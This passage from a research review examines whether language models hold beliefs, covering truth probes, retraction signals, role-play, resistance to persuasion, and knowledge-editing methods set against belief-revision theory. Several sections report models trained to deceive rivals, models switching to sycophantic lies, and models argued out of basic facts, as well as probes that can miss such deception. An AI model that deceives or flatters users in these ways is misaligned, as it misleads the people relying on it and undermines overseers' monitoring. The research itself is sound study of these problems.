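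The same comparison shows how much the choice of training statements matters. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements got 7% right in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the larger model. The 7% score is an almost complete reversal, as one would expect from a probe that had learned to check whether the bigger number comes first.

### The expected answer

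For most statements used to train probes, the truth is also what a helpful assistant would say. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the two with a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the expected answer.

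Reinforcement learning had taught one version of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, to deceive every rival. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when the speaker was a rival. The probe had in effect learned to detect the expected answer, for which its AUROC was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still detect the true value from the same activations, with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who relied on the first probe alone might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

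The prompt states the secret value, so the better probe may only have detected a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. The argument about labels still holds, because an experimenter cannot tell which of two properties a probe detects if they coincide in every training example. Training a new probe for each condition is also a problem, because part of an apparent change in the model may be a change in the probe. Across 14 wordings of an instruction, newly trained probes gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000.

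None of these controls separates truth from consensus, because probe builders choose uncontroversial statements, for which the truth is also what nearly everyone writes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models in a setting where "true" meant only the most frequent answer, and an internal signal of this kind still arose. Distinguishing truth from consensus would require statements that most texts get wrong.

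### One truth direction or several

If a network has a single representation of truth, a probe trained on geography should also work on logic and ethics, and should detect when the model lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements.

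They added two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation. They labelled those true statements as lies.

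Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, sycophancy and the dishonest persona. The sycophancy labels may be part of the reason, because they record whether the model abandoned its own answer, and that answer might have been wrong. The result for the dishonest persona is harder to explain. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 there, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for whatever the user expects should score near 1. A score near chance suggests that the prompt disturbed the signal the probes were trained to detect.

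A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that both sides of an older dispute are right, because some directions mark truth in general and others mark it in only one domain. To find the domain-specific directions, they removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked in their own domain but performed at about chance in others.

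They could also use a probe's similarity to one trained on the target set to predict how well it would transfer, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Their measure of similarity weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. This makes the close fit less surprising, because a probe whose scores agree with those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too.

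Post-training appears to change this structure. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth were worse at detecting sycophantic lies after post-training. Their AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the eight-billion-parameter version. This fits the evidence that rewarding approval can lead a model to say things that are not true, but it does not show that the change in structure causes sycophancy.

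### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers, but Harding's conditions for a representation require that the model also use the information. Researchers test this by steering, which means shifting the model's activations along a direction as it runs and checking whether its output changes.

Ying and colleagues did this with the eight-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, useful for monitoring the model but not part of how it chooses answers.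 The general direction also mixed factual truth with sycophancy, so factual questions were not an ideal test of it. The effects were small and did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

Yang and Jia (2025) found a signal with much more influence in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They studied retraction, in which a model takes back an answer immediately and without prompting. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". If it gives a different birthplace when asked about her separately, it has the information needed to notice the mistake.

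Yang and Jia collected such cases from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and let each model continue writing after its wrong answer. On questions about people's professions and birthplaces, Llama 3.1 retracted 26% of its wrong answers, OLMo 2 retracted 13% and Qwen 2.5 retracted 11%. The rates were lower on questions that asked for the child of a given parent.

Yang and Jia then trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from three general quiz datasets, none of which involved retraction. The probe's score for an answer predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. They call this score the model's belief at that moment, as opposed to the knowledge it shows when asked a separate question. Ordinary uncertainty did not explain the result. Three measures based on the spread of the model's predictions or repeated answers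 predicted retraction hardly better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533.

For the steering test, they subtracted the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones. They added or subtracted this difference at the last token of a new answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 when they also appended the word "is", so that the model could not simply stop.

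| Steering | Wrong answers retracted | Retracted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 83% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 97% | 50% |
| Towards "correct" | 32% | 98% |

The signal clearly affects what the model does. When steered towards "incorrect", though, the model withdrew right answers about as readily as wrong ones, since the test had roughly equal numbers of each. Without the added word, the same steering made the model far less likely to stop straight after the answer. It went on to mention details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to contradict itself. Steering also changed the information about the answer that later tokens received, and this change accounted for most of the effect on retraction.

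This is good evidence for a notion of correctness in the sense of an internal representation, because the signal governs behaviour and can be wrong, as a belief can. It is weaker evidence that the signal represents truth, because on these questions it often did not match the facts, including facts the model could state when asked directly. After Yang and Jia further trained Llama to say whether its answer was correct, it rejected 85% of wrong answers to new questions of the same kind, and the original probe's score matched the facts more closely.

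The retraction rate was higher, at 53%, in a larger Llama with 70 billion parameters, although the probe predicted retraction somewhat less well in that model. Yang and Jia excluded models that reason at length before answering, which often retract what they have written.

### Role-play

Probe results can also differ from what a model says when it speaks as someone else. A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the model's internal signal changes along with its words, using ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras.

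For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true statements averaged 1. They also measured behaviour with two tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted claims. In one, they asked the model whether it was sure of a false claim it had just asserted. In the other, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim.

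The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 after three kinds of further training. Character training first teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on descriptions of itself in that role. The last row shows, for comparison, the model after training on bad medical advice had made it harmful more generally.

| Further training | Change in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
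|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character answers took on the character's identity in 98% of tests, but it usually retracted the character's false beliefs when challenged. It stood by 65% of the true claims the character would have accepted. It often stayed in character while retracting, so it had not simply abandoned the role. In this case, the probe and the behaviour both suggest that the model was playing a part.

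The probe's scores and the model's behaviour agree to some extent even for individual claims. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average on the probe and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

In the last two rows, character training made the model slightly more willing to stand by false claims than training on bad medical advice did, but it moved the probe less than half as far. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the two rows use different claims, with the last including denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the model strongly defended some kinds of harmful falsehood even though the probe hardly moved. Judging these models by the probe alone would therefore lead to a different conclusion than judging them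 only by their willingness to defend false claims.

The probe may be partly responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on each further-trained model, the practice that Jayabahu warns about. When they repeated the measurements with the original probe, they confirmed that the scores of false claims had risen. They did not confirm that character training lowered the scores of present-day truths that the character's era would have rejected. That result was supported by a behavioural test, in which the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

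The probe also seems to give higher scores to claims that many texts once made or that merely sound reasonable. After training on in-character answers, falsehoods that people in the past believed scored 0.43. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 in the original model, well above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

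The study bears mainly on correctness as an internal representation.

### Whether one belief explains many choices

People usually judge what someone believes from what that person says and does across many situations. Smolin and Wilder applied this approach to language models, without examining their internal states. They gave each model 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

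For each case, the researchers asked for 16 separate responses, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decision prompts gave a probability threshold for acting, some described how bad each kind of mistake would be, and some offered a bet. For example, if missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, a doctor should order the test when the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that estimates the probability at 15% should then decline the test. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the same model should order the test.

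Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. The probability of saying yes to decision $j$ is then

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$. A higher belief always makes a yes more likely. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the point at which the model switches from no to yes and how sharply it does so. After estimating the constants from other cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of the responses to a new case and predicted the rest.

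For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Replacing the single number with two did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The models also differed in how well they followed the stated odds. Gemma 3 with four billion parameters acted at different thresholds depending on whether the prompt described a bet or the penalties for mistakes, even when the two descriptions were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, showed almost no such difference. In the best models, the probability given when asked had more than 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief.

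A model's belief about a case can depend on the reasoning it has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked each for a probability. About half of the variation came from which piece of reasoning came before the question. Such beliefs are therefore partly specific to a conversation. Similarly, Yang and Jia's signal can differ from the answer the model gives when asked separately.

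The study concerns behaviour, specifically coherence in single decisions about yes-or-no questions. The inferred belief could still be wrong, because a model consistently mistaken about kidney disease would be just as predictable.

### Giving up basic facts under argument

A model that answers separate questions coherently may still change its view when someone disputes it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* whether models protect a few basic facts the way people protect their most central beliefs. They tried to make models give up five such facts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is round, that evolution is real, that the Apollo landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

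The researchers offered no evidence against any of these facts. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or said openly that it no longer took a position on the true one, but not if it only admitted that it could not be certain.

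All eight models in the October 2025 group abandoned every fact, typically after three to eight turns. A second group of eight, available in February 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, and rejected premises that would have led them into a contradiction. But the researchers eventually found an argument that worked on each of them. These models typically conceded that their confidence only reflects their training data, applied this concession to the fact, and then abandoned it. The most resistant models did so only after the researchers criticised the way the models were arguing.

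Sokol and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the model gave way in any of five runs, so the study shows that models can be led to give way but not how often an ordinary user would manage it. They also did not try the same script on people. The two ways of giving up are very different. Someone who responds to a sceptical argument by suspending judgement about everything may be making a philosophical mistake, but has not accepted that the earth is flat.

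These results are direct evidence of how models behave, but only weak evidence of what they aim at. A model that changes its answer about the earth's shape because a user asks for trust seems to be seeking approval rather than truth. But it may instead have started to play along. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that openly did so, but they could not rule out silent pretence. Sturgeon and colleagues' results make pretence a serious possibility, because prompts changed what their models asserted but had little effect on the truth signal. Reading a probe at the moment a model changes its answer would help to decide between the two explanations. Sokol and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not carry it out.

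### Answers to neighbouring questions

A model's resistance to misleading context may depend on how much else it knows about the subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Giving the same answer each time a question is repeated is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep that answer when given misleading context.

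They proposed a measure that also counts related questions. If the target question asks who held an office in a mathematical society, the neighbouring questions might ask about that person's career. With $\hat p^*$ for the share of correct answers to the target question and $\hat p_i$ for the share of correct answers to neighbour $i$, the score is

$$S = \hat p^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}.$$

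Suppose a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The four neighbour rates multiply to 0.36, so the score is the fourth root of 0.36, or about 0.77.

Xu and colleagues calculated this score for 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. Among the facts that a model had answered perfectly, they compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows how far accuracy fell when other agents applied social pressure.

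| Model | Neighbouring answers mostly right | Neighbouring answers often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Facts with well-known neighbours were clearly more stable, but still far from fully stable. The difference between the two groups showed no clear trend with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step before answering sometimes made the results worse.

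This is evidence about correctness in the behavioural sense. Calling the score a measure of consistency is slightly inaccurate, because it counts whether the neighbouring answers are right, not whether they agree with the target answer. A model whose answers about a subject were false but perfectly consistent with each other would score low. The comparison also does not show that knowing the neighbouring facts protects a fact, since something else could make a model both better informed about a subject and harder to mislead.

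Xu and colleagues came closer to a causal test by teaching Qwen2.5 a set of 100 facts it had not known. Training on reworded questions and answers raised the model's accuracy from 5% to 92%, but its accuracy in the stress tests averaged only 31%. They then trained the model to keep the same answer when related or irrelevant text came before the question. Accuracy in the stress tests rose to 61%, while accuracy without pressure stayed about the same, at 93%. This method directly taught the model to ignore its context, which could explain the gain without a better connected body of knowledge. The result for reworded questions matters more for knowledge editing, because it shows that a model can answer reworded questions about a new fact correctly and still answer wrongly when the surrounding text contradicts that fact.

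## How editing methods write a fact, and what their equations do with a conflict

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are three of the best-known locate-then-edit methods. Each calculates a change to one or a few of the network's weight matrices, and the formula it uses largely determines what happens when two edits conflict.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the feed-forward part as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, they write its output for an input vector $x$ as

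$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $f$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $K$ is a key, a pattern to compare with the input. The corresponding row of $V$ is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the input fits the key.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows. But a single entry rarely determines the output. A typical input activates hundreds of entries in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry.

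ROME and its successors use a different version of this idea. They treat all the activations between the two matrices as one key, $k$, and the layer's whole output as one value, $v$. The second matrix, which they call $W$, then does the lookup: $Wk = v$. If a subject's key is $(1,0)$ and its value should be $(4,0)$, the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns that value. The second column is free for another subject with the key $(0,1)$. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but the keys of different subjects overlap, so writing one value usually disturbs others a little.

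### How ROME writes one fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time, and restoring the state in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed much more than attention did. This shows which activations matter for recall, but not that the fact is stored only in the weights there.

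ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) therefore changes one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network, in three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The method runs text ending in the subject's name through the model and records the layer's activations at the name's last token. It averages them over 50 short random openings to get the key $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** It searches for an output vector $z$ that would make the model give the new object. The search minimises
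$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$
Here $P$ is the model's prediction, $P_z$ is its prediction with $z$ in place of the layer's output, $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt and $x_j$ is one of $N$ random openings. The second term measures how much the model's continuation of $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", has changed. The best $z$ becomes the value $v_*$.
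3. **Insert the pair.** The method replaces $W$ with
$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

In the last formula, $\hat W$ is the edited matrix and $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are now the keys of associations that the layer already holds. Nobody has a list of these keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The vector $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output $v_*$ and the current output $Wk_*$, divided by a number chosen so that $\hat Wk_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. Many other matrices would also map $k_*$ to $v_*$, but this one changes the outputs for the existing keys least, measured by total squared error.

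The formula also determines how far an edit spreads. For another subject with key $z'$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} z'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix and the edited key is $(1,0)$, a subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change, and one with the key $(0,1)$ receives none. An edit therefore spreads within the layer to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact implies anything about them.

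In one example from *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama model with the claim that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. When they asked about his teammate Stephen Curry, the model generated text crediting Curry with a championship at the Toronto Raptors, a team he has never played for. The edit still scored perfectly on edit success and locality.

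### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME's requirement that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ covers one association at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the two methods balance the same goals, but MEMIT replaces the exact requirement with a squared error:

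$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2 .$$

The columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the keys and values of existing associations, and those of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top .$$

The derivation assumes that pre-training had already found the best fit for the old pairs, so that $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this leaves a formula for the change $\Delta = \hat W - W$:

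$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1 .$$

$R$ is the old weights' error on the new facts. $C_0$ stands for $K_0K_0^\top$, which MEMIT estimates from a sample of inputs. MEMIT multiplies this estimate by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect existing associations.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, using six in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The first layer makes a sixth of the necessary change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, 96.7% of the new answers were correct, compared with 21.0% when ROME wrote the same facts one after another.

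Repeated batches of edits can still damage a model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, therefore stopped trading protection against edit success and restricted the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. They find the directions that existing keys hardly use, collect them as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

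$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 ,$$

so the outputs for the protected keys stay the same. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key $(0,1)$ means that edits can change only the first column of $W$. Protecting $(1,0)$ as well would make any edit impossible.

With a further term for the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, AlphaEdit's full change to the weights is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1},$$

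where the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

The guarantee is limited. Few eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the sampled keys point in each direction, are exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. Gu and colleagues found that, with this threshold, the protected part had fewer than 20 dimensions out of more than 10,000. In Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the method wrote 2,000 facts into an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 99% edit success, much as Fang and colleagues had reported, but the locality score fell from 89% to 69%. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

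### Two contradictory edits, worked by hand

Suppose one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and another moves it to London. Both edits have the same subject, so they have the same key, $k = (1,0)$. Let the value for Paris be $(4,0)$ and the value for London be $(0,4)$, and let the layer start at zero. The coordinates are the scores for Paris and London. A softmax turns them into probabilities, so the output $(4,0)$ gives Paris a probability of $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or 98%.

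Solving for both edits together, without the term that protects old associations, means minimising

$$\|\hat W k - (4,0)\|^2 + \|\hat W k - (0,4)\|^2 .$$

The minimum is at the average, $\hat W k = (2,2)$, which gives each city 50%. Adding the protection term with $C_0 = cI$ changes the output to $(4,4)/(c+2)$. The scores are smaller but still equal, so the term does not resolve the conflict.

If ROME instead applies the edits one after the other, the Paris edit first makes the output $(4,0)$. The London edit then requires $\hat W k = (0,4)$ exactly, so London's probability is 98% and nothing remains of the Paris edit at this key.

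AlphaEdit does not behave this way, because its formula protects earlier edits. After the Paris edit, let $d$ be the change that the London edit makes to the output for this key. If the projection leaves the key unchanged, and ignoring the penalty on large changes, the method minimises

$$\|(4,0) + d - (0,4)\|^2 + \|d\|^2 .$$

The solution is $d = (-2,2)$, and the output is again $(2,2)$. If the penalty applies to both edits, the output is $(4/3,4/3)$, which is also an even split.

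| Procedure | Output for the Space Needle | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits solved together | (2, 2) | 50% | 50% |
| ROME, Paris and then London | (0, 4) | 2% | 98% |
| AlphaEdit, Paris and then London | (2, 2) | 50% | 50% |

An even split is a poor outcome when the newer edit is a correction. If an editor records a new president and, after the next election, the successor, AlphaEdit's formula weights both edits equally unless someone removes the earlier key from $K_p$. ROME's rule suits this case, but it would also replace a correct fact with a later mistake.

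The averaging follows from the equations for any two edits with the same key and equal weight. The percentages are only illustrative, because later layers of a real network process the average further and may make one city more likely.

### Sharing a key is not the same as contradicting

Compatible facts can collide in the same way. "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" have the same key because they have the same subject. ROME computes the key from text that ends with the subject, so a relation that comes afterwards cannot affect it. *SUIT* (2025) accordingly assigns the subject to the key and the relation and object to the value, though some papers describe the key as encoding both the subject and the relation.

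Suppose an output has four coordinates, two for scoring rival sports and two for scoring rival countries. The values are $(4,0,0,0)$ for basketball and $(0,0,4,0)$ for England. Averaging them gives $(2,0,2,0)$, which lowers the probability of each correct answer from 98% to 88%. Averaging ten such facts about one person would lower it to about 60%, and in a real model the old answers often start with an advantage.

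The error that remains after solving does not indicate whether two facts contradict each other. The table shows the smallest total squared error for four pairs of edits, assuming that the two values in each pair each have length 4 and are at right angles, and that different subjects have keys at right angles.

| Pair of edits | Do they contradict? | Same key? | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
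| The Space Needle is in Paris / the Space Needle is in London | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| John Smith plays basketball / John Smith comes from England | No | Yes | 16 |
| Australia's capital is Sydney / Canberra is Australia's capital | Yes | No | 0 |
| John Smith plays basketball / Paul Morand comes from China | No | No | 0 |

The formula stores the contradiction about Australia without error because "Australia" and "Canberra" are different subjects. A large error only indicates that the edits assign different values to the same key.

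Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, observed such collisions in practice. Batch size hardly affected MEMIT's success rate when the edits were about different subjects, but the rate fell below 50% with ten edits about one subject. For this test, they replaced many different subjects with the name John Smith, so some of the facts may also have contradicted each other.

Their remedy is to search for one value that makes all the new facts about a subject likely. In the example, this could be $(4,0,4,0)$, which gives both basketball and England 98%. But a single value cannot make both Paris and London likely. If $q$ is the probability of Paris, and Paris and London are the only possible answers, the search minimises $-\log q - \log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. The calculation is the same for a pre-training corpus that gives two answers equally often, so when facts contradict each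 other, both the editing objective and the pre-training loss are lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies of the answers.

Even research on "conflicts" between edits may concern only the geometry of the keys. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, edit a model for several kinds of task in succession. For each set of keys $K_i$, they take the space $N_i$ of changes that leave its outputs untouched, and define a Conflict Index for each layer:

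$$1 - \frac{\dim(N_i \cap N_j)}{\min(\dim N_i, \dim N_j)} .$$

The index measures the share of its room for further edits that a method loses when it must protect both sets instead of only the more restrictive one. At 0 the method loses none of that room, and at 1 it loses all of it. The index does not depend on the values, so it would be 0 for the Paris and London edits, which have identical keys.

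"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (Meng et al.), the paper that introduced MEMIT, deals with contradictions before the calculation starts. It requires that a list of edits never assign two different objects to the same subject and relation, so a list that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player can't also make him a footballer. This rule excludes the Paris and London pair from a single batch. It doesn't exclude the contradiction about Australia, and it wrongly treats two professions of one person as a conflict.

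### What belief revision requires

Philosophers have a more demanding account of what should happen when a new belief contradicts old ones. The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents someone's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The result of revising $K$ by a new sentence $p$ is $K*p$. Among other things, it must satisfy:

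- **Success:** $p$ is in $K*p$.
- **Consistency:** $K*p$ contains no contradiction, unless $p$ is itself contradictory.

The theory reaches this result in two stages. With $\div$ for removing a belief and $+$ for adding one together with its consequences,

$$K*p = (K \div \neg p) + p .$$

Suppose someone believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that it is in the United States, that Paris is in France, and that no building stands in two places. Before adding "The Space Needle is in Paris", they must give up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply it is not there. They could give up the general rule about buildings, but AGM allows some beliefs to be held more firmly than others, and general rules usually rank higher than single facts. So they give up the beliefs that the Space Needle is in Seattle and in the United States, and their new beliefs include the consequence that it is in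 France.

ROME's formula guarantees something like Success, because the edited layer returns exactly the value chosen to produce the new answer. It has no counterpart to Consistency, because it overwrites the old value for the same key but does not account for other beliefs that imply the old answer. When MEMIT solves for two contradictory edits together, it does not guarantee even Success, because the model may not clearly give either answer.

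Protecting existing associations can make the model less consistent. After the Paris edit, the model should no longer name the Space Needle as a landmark of Seattle, but that association belongs to the subject "Seattle", whose output the formulas are designed to preserve. An AGM revision also keeps as much as possible, but only what is compatible with the new belief.

Revision also depends on why someone holds a belief. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. A list of triples would be identical for the two men, so an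 editing method could not use it to determine which revision is correct.

AGM is an idealisation, and it needs a ranking of beliefs that it does not supply. Its most disputed requirement for revision is success, which means that the new claim must always be accepted. Some later theories let a person reject a claim that contradicts a set of core beliefs, but editing formulas do not allow this.

An edit may still change the model's answers about related facts, even though nothing in the formula requires it to. If the model works out the Space Needle's country by first retrieving its city, its later layers will use the edited city, Paris, and may produce France. If the model has stored the country separately, it may still answer "the United States". The equations do not determine which happens, so finding out requires experiments.

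### The critique by Hase and colleagues

Hase and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted the aims of belief revision without settling what makes a revision good. One difficulty is that a new fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, Canadian, or from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

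An editor can easily write "compatriot of Trudeau" as a triple with Obama as its subject. The formulas then change the output for Obama's key and protect the output for Trudeau's, but they don't make the two nationalities agree. Even if they did, a researcher checking the result would not know what probability the model should give to "Obama is Canadian". The same problem arises with ordinary updates. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several new addresses would be plausible.

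Another objection is that edits lack context. People interpret a claim using the conversation around it and what they know about its source. An edit containing only the claim that the Space Needle is in London provides neither. Hase and colleagues point out that developers have incompatible wishes, since they want a model to accept any correction from a trusted editor but also to resist false claims from untrustworthy users. Without a source, nobody can say whether the model should accept the edit. This problem comes from how the task is defined, not from a particular formula.

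The form of the edit also provides no way to specify moderate confidence. If a source is right 80% of the time, a model should often remain somewhat unsure of what the source reports. But ROME's search for a value keeps raising the probability of the new object towards 100%, limited only by the other term in its objective and by when the search stops. Hase and colleagues add that a model can express doubt either through its probabilities or in words, as in "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure", and changing one doesn't necessarily change the other.

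If a model simulates many authors, it is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. ROME averages over random openings, which in effect tries to write the fact for all of them. This may be too broad, because a simulated author from 1962, when the Space Needle opened, should still place it in Seattle. It may also be too narrow, because 50 short strings of random text cover few of the contexts that bring out different simulated authors. MEMIT's definition of a valid list fits the view of a model as a database, because it leaves the person making the edits to remove contradictions.

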